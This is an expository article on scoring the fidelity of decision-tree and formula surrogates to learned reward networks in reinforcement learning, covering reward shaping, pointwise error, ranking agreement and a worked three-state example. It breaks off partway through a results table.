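# Measuring how faithfully a tree or formula reproduces a learned reward function

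## What is being compared and what the score is for

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The reward function takes one step of the agent's behaviour and returns a number, higher for better behaviour. For many tasks nobody can write this function by hand, so developers train a neural network on human judgements to compute the reward. Such a *reward network* can be good enough to train an agent, but nobody can tell what it rewards by looking at its thousands of weights.

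One remedy is to fit a small model, such as a decision tree with a few branches or a short formula, to the network's outputs and read that model instead. The small model is called a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is how closely it matches the network. Fidelity needs a score because a bad surrogate is arguably worse than none, since it gives the reader a clear but wrong picture of what the agent will learn to do.

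### Rewards, returns and policies

At each step the environment is in some state s, the agent takes an action a, and the environment moves to a next state s′, possibly at random. The triple (s, a, s′) is a *transition*, and the reward function R gives it a number, R(s, a, s′). A *trajectory* is a sequence of transitions. Its *return* is the sum of the rewards along it, with later rewards marked down:

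G = R(s₀, a₀, s₁) + γR(s₁, a₁, s₂) + γ²R(s₂, a₂, s₃) + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its full value, and the discounted sum of an endless series of rewards of 1, one per step, is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10.

A *policy* is a rule for acting that gives the probability of each action in each state. Running a policy can produce different trajectories, and the average of their returns is the policy's expected return. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return, so more than one policy can be optimal.

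*Regret* compares two reward functions, R₁ and R₂, by the behaviour they lead to. It is how much less return the optimal policy for R₂ earns than the optimal policy for R₁, when both are scored under R₁. Regret depends on the environment as well as on the rewards. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) gives the extreme case of an environment that jumps to a random state whatever the agent does. Every policy then earns the same return, so regret is zero however different the two rewards are.

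### How a reward network learns from comparisons

The usual recipe comes from Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two clips of the agent, each one to two seconds long, and marks which is better. The person can also call them equal, or decline to compare them, in which case the pair drops out of the data. The network assigns a reward to every step of both clips. The two totals then give a predicted probability that the person prefers clip 1:

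P(1 over 2) = exp(total₁) / (exp(total₁) + exp(total₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for turning pairwise choices into ratings, much like Elo ratings in chess. Two options with equal totals are equally likely to be chosen, and an option that leads by 1 has about a 73% chance. Training adjusts the network to make people's recorded choices more probable, by minimising the cross-entropy between predictions and labels. Christiano and colleagues also averaged several networks and assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time.

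*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) still presents this recipe as the standard framework, and the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives the usual reward model for chatbot answers from the same formula.

The reward network is trained on comparisons between totals, not on the correct reward for each step, and many different functions produce the same comparisons. Adding 5 to every output, for instance, raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so no prediction changes. Christiano and colleagues therefore rescaled the outputs to a mean of zero and a fixed spread before training an agent on them. A surrogate fitted to the raw outputs will copy arbitrary features such as this offset.

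### Fitting a tree or a formula to the network

To make a surrogate, one collects a set of transitions, runs the network on each, and fits a small model to the resulting input-output pairs. If the model is a regression tree, the fitting algorithm starts with all the transitions in one group. It tries every threshold on every feature and chooses the split that most reduces the variance of the network's outputs within the resulting groups. It then splits those groups in the same way until the tree reaches a size limit. Each final group, or leaf, predicts the average of the network's outputs for the transitions in it. A pruning pass may then remove splits that add little.

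The corresponding technique for formulas is symbolic regression, which searches for a readable expression that reproduces the trained model. *Demystifying Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies such methods to policies that control mobile-phone networks.

Frosst and Hinton pointed out in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree* (2017) that the lower nodes of a tree receive only a small share of the training data and tend to overfit, but that a trained network can label as much extra data as needed. The harder decision is which transitions to label, since the tree will match the network where the data lie but may differ from it by any amount elsewhere.

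Russell and Santos fitted a simple model to a reward function in 2019. *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories* (2024) describes their work as imitating a neural network with a decision tree. According to Jenner and Gleave's *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022), Russell and Santos used the fitted model to identify which features mattered most. Jenner and Gleave warn that a simple model fitted this way will usually not be equivalent to the original reward.

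Most published "reward trees" were not built to reproduce a learned reward function. *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* (Bewley and Lecue, 2022) learns a tree directly from human comparisons, with no network involved. Its algorithm uses the comparisons to estimate an overall value for each trajectory, then divides that value evenly among the trajectory's time steps. The reward at each leaf is the average of the values assigned to the steps that fall in it. In the paper's three-leaf example, the reward is −1 if the state is below 0.5, and otherwise 0 or 1 depending on whether the action reaches 0.6. *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?* (Kalra and Brown, 2023) also trains on comparisons, using a tree with soft branches that ordinary gradient methods can adjust.

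A tree of this sort is the reward function the agent trains on. It has no separate original to reproduce, so fidelity in the sense used here does not apply. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) uses "fidelity" for how well a tree fits the preference data. A high figure there means that the tree agrees with people's recorded choices, rather than with a network.

The term "surrogate" is also ambiguous. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines a surrogate model as a readable substitute for an agent's *policy* and counts 17 works that use decision trees this way. *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses "surrogate reward" for a dense reward that stands in for a sparse one. Its method searches for formulas for that reward directly instead of copying a network. Readers need to know what a surrogate was compared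 with before they can interpret its fidelity score.

A soft tree can give two different reward functions. Kalra and Brown train theirs on an average over all leaves, weighted by the probability of reaching each one, but offer the output of the single most probable leaf for people to read. If a soft tree serves as a surrogate, the score should be calculated for the version that people will read.

### Fidelity, alignment and behaviour

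There are three separate questions here: whether the surrogate matches the network, whether the network matches what people want, and whether an agent trained on either one behaves well. The answer to any one can be yes while the answers to the others are no. Papers on learned rewards often answer one of these questions but are worded as if they had answered another.

Kalra and Brown give an example from CartPole, a standard exercise in which a cart must balance a pole without running off its track. Their simulated judge preferred trajectories that kept the pole within 12 degrees of upright and the cart within 2.4 units of the centre. The training trajectories came from random actions, under which the pole nearly always falls long before the cart nears the edge. As a result, the tree they learned, with three internal nodes and four leaves, contained the rule about the pole but no clear rule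 about the track. Agents trained on the tree still did about as well as agents trained on a reward network, as long as the cart started near the centre. Kalra and Brown call this silent misalignment, because the agents behave well even though the reward is wrong. They exposed it by starting the cart at the edge of the permitted range.

They also regard the reward network trained on the same data as biased. Fidelity is useful because it preserves such mistakes. A faithful surrogate for this network would leave out the track limit, as the network did. A surrogate that included the limit would be a better reward function but a less faithful surrogate, and an engineer reading it would wrongly conclude that the network had learned the limit.

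Judging a reward by the behaviour of an agent trained on it has other faults, which Gleave and colleagues set out. The agent may do badly because the training algorithm failed, even if the reward is fine, and it may do well even if the reward is wrong in places it had no need to visit. For example, if a user ranks three destinations and the learned reward swaps the second and third, the agent still goes to the favourite. The error shows only if the favourite is closed off and the agent heads for the place the user likes least. *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, by McKinney, Duan and colleagues, reports that some learned rewards cannot train a new agent from scratch. Most earlier work could miss this because it looked only at the agent trained alongside the reward.

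Policy surrogates can also perform well without matching the original policy. *ReShap* (2026) measures how much of a policy's return a readable copy keeps. For one policy, a decision tree kept 102.7% and logistic regression kept 107.0%. A copy that outscores the original presumably acts differently somewhere, unless the difference is due to luck in the test episodes. Another policy always took the same action, so every copy matched it, and the paper rightly treats that result as uninformative.

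A small reward error does not guarantee good behaviour either. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, show that a learned reward can have low error on its data and still produce a policy with large regret. They compare a learned reward with the true one, but the problem does not depend on those roles, so a tree with low error against a network can fail in the same way.

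That substitution comes up constantly, because most published tests of reward metrics compare a learned reward with a known true reward. The formulas accept any two reward functions, so they can also compare a tree with a network, but experience from the published tests is less applicable there. A network trained on noisy comparisons tends to differ from the true reward by scattered errors, whereas a small tree differs from its network by being flat over whole regions and jumping at the boundaries. A distance that counted as small in the published tests may therefore not be small for a tree.

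### Changes that leave the optimal policies alone

Two reward functions can assign different values to every transition and still have the same optimal policies. Three kinds of change to a reward function leave its optimal policies unchanged.

Multiplying every reward by a positive constant multiplies every return by it, so the ranking of policies stays put. Adding a constant c to every reward raises the return of every endless trajectory by c/(1 − γ), and again the ranking stays put. The less obvious change is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any bounded function Φ that gives a number to each state, called the potential, and add

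γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the reward of each transition. Ng and colleagues proved in 1999 that this preserves the optimal policies, and the proof is short. Along a trajectory, the shaping adds the following to the return:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁), so they cancel. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂), which the third cancels, and so on down the line. After T steps only the two ends of the sum survive:

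γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Because Φ is bounded and γ is less than 1, the first term goes to zero as T grows, so the new return is the old return minus Φ(s₀). A policy doesn't affect its starting state, so every policy's return from a given starting state changes by the same amount. The ranking of policies therefore stays the same, including which policies are optimal.

Adding a constant c to the reward is a special case of potential shaping. Gleave and colleagues note that setting the potential Φ to c/(γ − 1) in every state makes the shaping term equal to c everywhere.

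If episodes end, the argument also requires terminal states to have zero potential. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the intuition: each step adds the potential of the state it reaches, and the next step subtracts it. After a terminal state, there is no next step to subtract its potential. A constant shift breaks this condition. If the agent can end a task early or prolong it, a bonus of 1 per step can make prolonging it optimal.

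The cancellation also explains why potential-based shaping gives an agent no reason to run in circles. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a bicycle-riding agent from 1998 that received a bonus for progress towards its goal and learned to ride in circles to keep collecting it. With a potential-based bonus, individual steps of a loop can still bring a large bonus, but the discounted total reduces to the same leftover term for every policy.

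Gleave and colleagues gather all this into one definition. Rewards R₁ and R₂ are *equivalent* if, for some positive λ and some bounded potential Φ,

R₂(s, a, s′) = λR₁(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for every transition. Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies in every environment with those states, actions and discount, whatever its dynamics. The definition is also about as generous as it can be. Any added term that is not potential-based shaping will, for some reward and some dynamics, replace the optimal policies with entirely different ones.

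More changes to the reward are harmless when the environment is fixed. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) catalogue them in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. For example, if an action leads to one of two states at random, moving reward from one outcome to the other is harmless as long as the average stays the same. But they also prove that such a change can give an action any average reward in places where the dynamics differ from the original. So which reward functions should count as the same depends on whether the surrogate has to describe the network in one environment or in any.

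There are good reasons to expect reward networks to contain shaping. Skalse and colleagues show that even unlimited comparisons between full trajectories cannot detect shaping whose potential is equal at all starting states, although comparisons between arbitrary fragments can if people choose according to the Bradley–Terry model. People may also introduce shaping by preferring clips that show progress.

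Jenner and Gleave show that shaping can make a reward hard to interpret. They took a reward of 1 for a single goal square on a ten-by-ten grid and shaped it by distance from the goal, which made its heatmap hard to understand. Searching over potentials for the simplest equivalent reward recovered something close to the original. The same search helped less on rewards learned from comparisons, where a good deal of noise remained. They take this as a sign that the network had learned real errors as well as shaping. A surrogate of such a network can reasonably leave out the shaping, but it should be penalized for leaving out the errors. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues propose, ignores shaping by design, while plain numerical error counts it in full.

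Equivalent rewards have the same optimal policies, but real training may stop well short of optimal. Jenner and Gleave caution that shaping can make a task easier or harder to learn, so agents trained on two equivalent rewards may behave differently. A surrogate that drops the shaping correctly shows which policies are optimal under the network's reward, but it may be a poor guide to how quickly an agent will learn one.

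### A three-state example

An environment with three states, A, B and C, is enough to make the metrics give different results. The agent can move from any state to any state, including the one it is in, so choosing an action means choosing the next state s′. The discount is γ = 0.9, and episodes never end.

The reward network N assigns a reward of 1 for entering C, plus shaping with potential Φ = (0, 10, 20) for A, B and C. Staying in C counts as entering it. For example, the move from A to C gets a reward of 1 + 0.9 × 20 − 0 = 19. Three trees are candidate surrogates for N. Tree 1 assigns 1 for entering C and 0 otherwise. Tree 2 has the same shaping as N but assigns the reward of 1 for entering A instead of C. Tree 3 assigns 2 for entering A, 0 for B and 1 for C.

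| Move | N | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| A to B | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| A to C | 19 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| B to A | −10 | 0 | −9 | 2 |
| B to B | −1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B to C | 9 | 1 | 8 | 1 |
| C to A | −20 | 0 | −19 | 2 |
| C to B | −11 | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| C to C | −1 | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Best policy | go to C | go to C | go to A | go to A |

Tree 1 is equivalent to N, because adding the shaping back makes their two columns identical. Without that step, Tree 1 looks like a different function, and most people would pick Tree 2 as the match because it is never off by more than 1. Tree 1 is also far easier to read. It needs a single split, on whether the next state is C, while Tree 2 has nine different values and so needs nine leaves.

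The returns confirm the equivalence. Starting in A, an agent that goes to C and stays there receives 19 from N and then −1 at every later step, for a return of 19 − 9 = 10. Under Tree 1 it receives 1 at every step, so its return is also 10. Starting in C, the same policy has a return of −10 under N and 10 under Tree 1. The difference of 20 equals the potential of C, as the proof requires.

Someone who reads Tree 2 one row at a time can misjudge which behavior it favors. Staying in A forever earns a total of 10, while moving to C and staying there earns 0. The move itself earns 18, compared with 1 for each step in A, but the agent then loses 2 at every step it stays in C, which eventually cancels the 18.

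An agent trained to optimality on Tree 2 or Tree 3 goes to A and stays there, so its regret under N is 10 from every starting state. The example doesn't specify what people want, so this regret doesn't show whether the outcome is bad for anyone. If the designers wanted the agent in A, N would be the wrong network and Tree 2 would be the better reward to train on. Tree 1 would still be the tree to read to find out what N makes optimal, and the designers would discover their mistake by reading it.

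## Pointwise error between surrogate and network

The most direct way to score a surrogate is to run it and the network on the same transitions and measure how far apart their outputs are. Call the network's reward on the i-th of n transitions Nᵢ and the surrogate's reward Tᵢ. Four scores are common:

- Mean squared error: MSE = (1/n) Σ (Nᵢ − Tᵢ)²
- Mean absolute error: MAE = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ − Tᵢ|
- Coefficient of determination: R² = 1 − MSE / Var(N)
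- Correlation: ρ = Cov(N, T) / (sd(N) × sd(T))

One error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1 under mean squared error (MSE), but only as much as ten under mean absolute error (MAE). Both depend on the network's units, which are arbitrary, so an MSE of 0.5 is hard to interpret without knowing how much the network's rewards vary. R² corrects for this by dividing the MSE by the variance of those rewards and subtracting the result from 1. A perfect surrogate has an R² of 1, one that always predicts the network's average reward has an R² of 0, and one with a larger MSE than that has a negative R². Correlation is also unaffected by the surrogate's scale and offset, and its square is the R² that the surrogate would have after the best rescaling and shift.

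*Feature-Based Explainability of Transformer Scoring Models* (2026) fits simple models to neural networks that grade essays and uses R² as its main fidelity score. These networks resemble reward networks in that they also turn an input into one number. The paper cautions that some of its R² values come from the essays used for fitting and others from a held-out 20%. The two kinds aren't comparable. *LAMP* (2025) notes that adding predictors to a linear surrogate can never lower R² on the fitting data. The same is true of adding leaves to a tree, so a reported R² is much better evidence of fidelity if it comes from transitions that weren't used for fitting.

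### Scoring the three-state example

The three-state example has only nine possible transitions, so we can score the trees on all of them, weighting them equally. The variance of N is 126.9.

| | MSE | MAE | R² | Correlation with N | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 121.7 | 8.78 | 0.04 | 0.61 | go to C |
| Tree 2 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.995 | 0.998 | go to A |
| Tree 3 | 136.3 | 9.44 | −0.07 | −0.33 | go to A |

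The best policy under N is to go to C. Tree 1 is equivalent to N, but its R² is barely better than a constant's. Tree 2 sends the agent to the wrong state but scores almost perfectly on every measure. It is off by 1 on six moves and exact on the other three, so its MSE is 6/9.

This happens because the shaping has a variance of 120.7 over the nine moves, while the reward of 1 for entering C has a variance of 0.22. A surrogate that copies the shaping can therefore get the whole task wrong and lose only half a percentage point of R². Tree 1 does slightly better if rescaling is allowed, with an R² of 0.37 (the square of its correlation, 0.61), but Tree 2 still scores much higher.

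*Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports a related problem with ordinary regression networks. Surrogates with a high R² against a network often failed to recover whatever made the network more accurate than simpler models. That advantage can lie in the small share of variance that a surrogate misses. In several cases, the surrogates predicted the data worse than a linear model trained directly on the data.

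### Why a fitted tree inherits the problem

Nobody would write Tree 2 by hand, but a standard fitting algorithm is looking for trees like it, because it minimises squared error. Suppose a leaf contains m transitions, on which the network's average output is N̄, and the leaf predicts a constant c. Its total squared error is

Σ (Nᵢ − c)² = Σ (Nᵢ − N̄)² + m(N̄ − c)²

The first term doesn't depend on c and the second is zero when c = N̄. So the best prediction is the mean, and the error that remains is the variance within the leaf. The MSE of the whole tree is the average of these variances, weighted by the number of transitions in each leaf. This is why regression trees split on variance: the split that removes the most variance also removes the most squared error. (Under absolute error the best prediction would be the median.) If a split sends a fraction p of a group one way and the rest the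 other way, it reduces the group's MSE by

p(1 − p) × (difference between the two means)²

Suppose we now fit a tree to N, allowing yes/no questions about the current state and the next state. Splitting on whether the next state is C gives two groups of moves, with means of 9 and −5.5. This is an excellent split, reducing the variance by (1/3)(2/3)(14.5)² = 46.7. The resulting tree is Tree 1 multiplied by 14.5 and shifted down by 5.5, so it is equivalent to N.

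The algorithm doesn't choose it, because asking whether the *current* state is A gives a larger reduction of 50, with means of 9.3 and −5.7. The resulting tree gives a reward of 9.3 for every step that starts in A, wherever the step leads, so the best policy under the tree is to go to A and stay there. That policy has a regret of 10 under N. Asking whether the current state is C ties for the largest reduction, and the best policy under that tree avoids C and has the same regret.

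Giving the algorithm only the next state as input would have produced the right tree here, but no tree built that way could represent a reward that does depend on the state the agent is leaving.

### Formulas and the penalty on length

Symbolic regression has a larger space to search because it has to find the formula's shape as well as its constants. Many programs keep a population of formulas and repeatedly alter them, swapping parts between good ones and replacing parts at random. A longer formula can nearly always fit better, so the search needs to penalize length. *Improving Neural Symbolic Regression with a Diverse Prior and Post-training Alignment* (2026) scores each candidate on its fit, based on the root of the MSE divided by the spread of the data, and applies a penalty with weight λ to the number of nodes in the expression. The paper trains versions at λ = 0.05, 0.15 and 0.5 because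 the right weight depends on how much fit a user would give up for a shorter formula.

For a shaped reward, that trade can go badly wrong. Number the states A, B and C as 0, 1 and 2, and write x for the current state and x′ for the next. Then N is exactly

9x′ − 10x + (1 if x′ = 2, otherwise 0)

Without its last term, the formula becomes 9x′ − 10x, which has an MSE of 0.33 and an R² of 0.997, better than Tree 2. But this shorter formula is pure shaping, so every policy is equally good under it and it contains no information about which policies are optimal under the network. A length penalty is most likely to remove the last term, even though that term alone defines the task.

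### Reading an error-versus-size curve

Because size and error pull against each other, a fitting run usually yields a series of surrogates and a curve of error against size. Here is the curve for trees fitted to N, adding at each stage the split that removes the most error, with the tie broken in favour of asking about A:

| Leaves | MSE | R² | Best policy under the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 126.9 | 0 | any |
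| 2 | 76.9 | 0.39 | go to A |
| 3 | 45.7 | 0.64 | go to A |
| 4 | 30.2 | 0.76 | go to C |
| 5 | 19.1 | 0.85 | go to C, but from B by way of A |
| 9 | 0 | 1 | go to C |

The usual way to read such a curve is to find the size beyond which the error stops falling. *ORCAID* (2026), which fits rule-based surrogates to policies, enlarges each one until its error on test data stops improving. Here the error keeps falling until the tree has memorised every move, and the error column doesn't show that the policy changes between three leaves and four. Adding a fifth leaf lowers the error but makes the policy slightly worse.

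Large trees fitted to real networks may behave similarly. A network's outputs contain no measurement noise, and it can label any number of transitions, so test error can keep falling long after the tree has become too big to read. In that case, the size limit depends on how large a tree people are willing to read, and the curve shows how much error that limit adds.

A common rule for choosing a formula starts from the lowest error on the curve. *Learning Fast Monomial Orders for Gröbner Basis Computations* (2026), which distils agents that tune an algebra algorithm, limits the choice to formulas with a loss up to 1.5 times the minimum, then selects the one with the highest score, a measure of how sharply the error fell when the formula reached that length. Suppose N also contained irregularities, with a variance of 1, that no short formula could capture. The exact formula for the rest of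 N would have an MSE of 1, and the formula without the task term would have an MSE of 1.33. Both would qualify, and the one without the task term is shorter.

A second measure can change which formula looks best. *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026) fits formulas to a network that predicts how a physical system moves. The formula with the best pointwise fit had a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 23 did better when the researchers simulated whole trajectories. The study concerns dynamics, but for rewards too it seems better to use the curve to draw up a shortlist and then choose from it with a score closer to the intended use.

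Marcinkevičs and Vogt (2020), in *Interpretability and Explainability*, point out that decision trees rely on greedy splitting, which explores only a narrow part of the possible solutions. A curve that stays high may therefore reflect a poor search, and a good small tree may still exist. Size is only a rough measure of readability. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) acknowledges that a larger tree can be easier to read if its attributes are clearer. One symbolic reward in *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning* uses only 22 operations, but they include the tangent of a cosine, and the paper doesn't claim that anyone can interpret it.

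### Scale

Pointwise error penalizes harmless changes other than shaping. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) gives two counterexamples that involve no shaping. They use the L₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, which ranks surrogates in the same order as MSE.

Multiplying a reward R by a positive constant c doesn't change how it ranks policies, but the distance between R and cR grows without limit as c grows. For any positive ε, the rewards εR and −εR rank policies in opposite orders (unless all policies tie), yet the distance between them approaches zero as ε does.

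With N as the reward, comparing N with 10N gives an MSE of about 10,300. Comparing 0.01N with −0.01N gives an MSE of 0.05, lower than for any of the three trees, even though the surrogate penalizes exactly what the network rewards. R² is about −3 in the second case, which correctly indicates a poor surrogate, but it also wrongly indicates that 10N is a poor one. Correlation is right in both cases, with values of 1 and −1. It would be enough if scale and offset were the only harmless differences between rewards.

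A surrogate fitted directly to the network's outputs usually has about the right scale. Differences in scale matter more when somebody rescales one of the two rewards after fitting, or compares a surrogate with a second network trained on the same data.

### Rare large errors

All four scores are averages of some kind, so they can hide a few very large errors among many transitions. If a surrogate matches the network exactly on 9,999 transitions and is off by 10 on one, its MSE is 0.01.

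The clearest demonstration concerns policies, not rewards. Cyranka, Church and Lessard (2023), in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations*, studied short formulas that replace a neural network in swinging a pendulum upright and holding it there. One published formula had nearly the same average return over 100 episodes as a network, −150 against −149. The researchers then searched for the starting conditions that led to the worst returns over 1,000 steps. The worst they found were −426 for the network, −874 for the published formula and −9,870 for one of their own formulas, which is the return when the pendulum hangs straight down for the whole episode.

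These averages are of returns, but the same arithmetic applies to errors. The study also shows that a formula can fit the network's outputs well and still be a poor controller. When Cyranka and colleagues fitted a formula only to those outputs, its mean return was −1,061, and they then had to tune its constants for return to get a usable controller. In *From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026), which turns policies into lists of logical rules, finer rules agreed increasingly often with the network on held-out data, but the simulated lunar lander still crashed.

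A policy surrogate's mistakes can compound, because each one may move the agent to a state where the surrogate fits worse. A reward surrogate takes no actions, so its errors don't compound by themselves, but they matter when someone trains an agent on it or uses it to predict what such an agent would do. Training steers the agent towards high reward, so if the tree greatly overstates the reward of one rare transition, the agent may learn to seek it out. It therefore makes sense to report the largest error, and the transition where it occurs, alongside the average. Whether the sample includes such transitions depends on how it was chosen.

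### Scores in published work

Russell and Santos's *Explaining Reward Functions in Markov Decision Processes* (2019) fits decision trees and then ranks the features in two ways, according to Michaud, Gleave and Russell's *Understanding Learned Reward Functions* (2020). The global ranking uses Gini importance, which adds up how much each feature's splits improve the tree. The local ranking uses LIME, which fits a simple model around a single input to find what matters there. If the two rankings correlate well, Russell and Santos treat the features as a trustworthy explanation.

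Comparing feature rankings checks consistency but can't replace a fidelity score, because two rankings can agree while the tree's outputs are far from the reward's. Importance also has no sign, so a tree and its negative have the same Gini importances even though their rewards have opposite signs.

Michaud and colleagues object to using a surrogate at all, because a simplified model may miss some of the reward function's failure modes. They instead examine the network directly by measuring how its output responds to changes in the input. One of their experiments also shows pointwise error overstating a difference, though it compares a learned reward with the true one rather than a surrogate with a network. The true reward was 1 for reaching a goal square in a small grid and 0 otherwise. The network had learned roughly "1 if no goal is visible after the move". In a new grid with two goals,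 one goal stayed visible when the agent reached the other, so the network gave about 0 where the true reward was 1, and slightly negative values elsewhere. Agents trained on the two rewards nevertheless earned almost identical returns, presumably because reaching a goal still gave a higher reward than not reaching one.

The disagreement was still real. The researchers point out that if the grid contained an object that removed all the goals, the learned reward would send the agent to it. A surrogate that left out the odd rule would have hidden this.

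Fitting a tree or a single formula to a reward network still appears to be rare, and recent work mostly explains reward models in other ways. *Learning Explainable Dense Reward Shapes via Bayesian Optimization* (2025) comes closest. It uses penalised linear regression to divide a reward model's score for one text among the words, so that the parts add up to approximately that score. Each regression is fitted to a single text, so a small error doesn't show that any single rule describes the model. *RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes in plain language what a reward model responds to, and gets feedback on the descriptions by rewriting answers and rescoring them. Its explanations don't output a reward for each transition, so an MSE can't be computed for them.

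Anyone who reports the fidelity of a reward tree therefore has no customary score or threshold to use. An R² of 0.9 may be good for an essay grader, but nobody has established whether it is good enough for a reward function.

### Where pointwise error is the right score

Pointwise error is a very good way to find where a surrogate and a network disagree. For each leaf of a tree, the MSE is the variance of the network's outputs in that leaf plus the squared gap between their mean and the leaf's prediction. Changing the leaf's prediction fixes a large gap, while reducing a large variance requires another split.

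*Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour by Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares a tree of 17 leaves with an oracle, a known reward formula. The overall correlation was 0.903, but plotting the rewards leaf by leaf showed that leaf 16 covered a wide range of oracle rewards, including several very negative ones. The researchers suggest splitting that leaf again, perhaps at an altitude of 50. The same plot works with a network in place of the oracle.

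In the three-state example, Tree 1 predicts 1 for every transition into C, while N gives 19, 9 and −1 when the agent comes from A, B and C respectively. N's output falls by 10 each time the potential of the starting state rises by 10. An engineer who sees such a regular pattern should suspect shaping before adding more leaves.

Shaping and scale are no longer harmless when the reward values themselves matter. Suppose a monitoring system raises an alarm whenever the network's reward for a step falls below −5. N triggers it on the moves B to A, C to A and C to B. Tree 2 triggers it on the same moves, and Tree 1 never does. Tree 2 is therefore the better surrogate for predicting when the alarm will sound. For that purpose, the share of transitions on which the surrogate and the network fall on different sides of the threshold is a more useful score than MSE or regret.

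## Agreement on which trajectories are better

Training pushes an agent towards trajectories with high returns, so its behaviour depends on which trajectories come out ahead. A surrogate can misjudge single transitions and still get this right. Checking it takes four steps:

1. Collect a set of trajectories.
2. Run the surrogate and the network on every transition, and sum the discounted rewards along each trajectory. Each trajectory now has two returns.
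3. Pair the trajectories up.
4. Count the pairs in which the same trajectory has the higher return under both.

The *ranking agreement* is the share of trajectory pairs that the learned reward and the tree or formula rank the same way. It doesn't depend on the scale of either reward, and computing it doesn't require training an agent. A hundred trajectories give 4,950 pairs, but each trajectory appears in 99 of them, so the pairs aren't independent and error bars should come from resampling trajectories rather than pairs.

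The sum in step 2 should normally use the agent's discount. Suppose the agent in the three-state example starts in A and acts for 30 steps. Without discounting, going to C and staying there earns 19 − 29 = −10 under N, less than the 0 for staying in A. With γ = 0.9, the returns are 10.4 and 0, so going to C is better. But undiscounted sums are right for testing whether the surrogate reproduces the network's predictions of human choices, because such networks are usually trained on undiscounted totals of short clips.

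### Four scores for the same pairs

The *0-1 preference loss* is the share of pairs that the surrogate gets wrong. Bewley and colleagues count an error whenever the predicted probability of the recorded choice is 0.5 or less, so ties count as errors. A surrogate that always outputs the same reward therefore has a loss of 1 on trajectories of equal length, while random guessing has a loss of about 0.5.

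The *Bradley–Terry log loss* takes the size of the difference into account. If the trajectory with the higher return under the network leads by d under the surrogate, the loss for that pair is

ln(1 + e⁻ᵈ)

The loss is 0.31 for a lead of 1, 0.69 for a tie and 1.31 for a deficit of 1. Unlike the 0-1 loss, it changes when somebody rescales the surrogate. Even a perfect copy of the network has a loss above zero, because it gives close pairs probabilities near one half. If the network gives the first trajectory a probability p of being chosen and the surrogate gives it q, one can instead use the loss −p ln q − (1 − p) ln(1 − q), which is lowest when q = p.

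*Kendall's τ* is the number of pairs in the same order minus the number in opposite order, divided by the number of pairs. It runs from −1 to 1. Without ties, τ is twice the ranking agreement minus 1, as *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (2024) shows for scores of machine translation, so a τ of 0.5 means that 75% of pairs agree. A common variant, τ-b, adjusts for ties:

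τ-b = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y))

Here P is the number of trajectory pairs that the surrogate and the network rank in the same order, Q is the number they rank in opposite orders, X is the number tied only under the surrogate, and Y is the number tied only under the network.

Gleave and colleagues introduced *Episode Return Correlation* (ERC) as a baseline for EPIC. It is the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. Earlier researchers had drawn scatter plots of one reward's returns against another's, and ERC measures how far such a plot is from a rising straight line. Despite its name, ERC is a distance, so 0 is best and 1 is worst.

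Because ERC uses the returns themselves, a few extreme trajectories can dominate it. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) gives an example from translation scoring in which adding one outlier gives a noisy set of scores a Pearson correlation of 0.99, while Kendall's τ is 0.82. A few crashes with very negative returns could have the same effect. ERC would then be low for any surrogate that gives crashes very low returns, however badly it ranks the other trajectories.

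### Scoring the three-state example

This example uses five two-step trajectories that start in A. A-C-C, for instance, means moving to C and staying there, and its return under N is 19 + 0.9 × (−1) = 18.1.

| Trajectory | N | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-C-C | 18.1 | 1.9 | 16.2 | 1.9 |
| A-B-C | 17.1 | 0.9 | 16.2 | 0.9 |
| A-B-B | 8.1 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| A-C-A | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 2.8 |
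| A-A-A | 0 | 0 | 1.9 | 3.8 |

The five trajectories make ten pairs, which give these scores:

| | Pairs in N's order | Mean log loss | τ-b | ERC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
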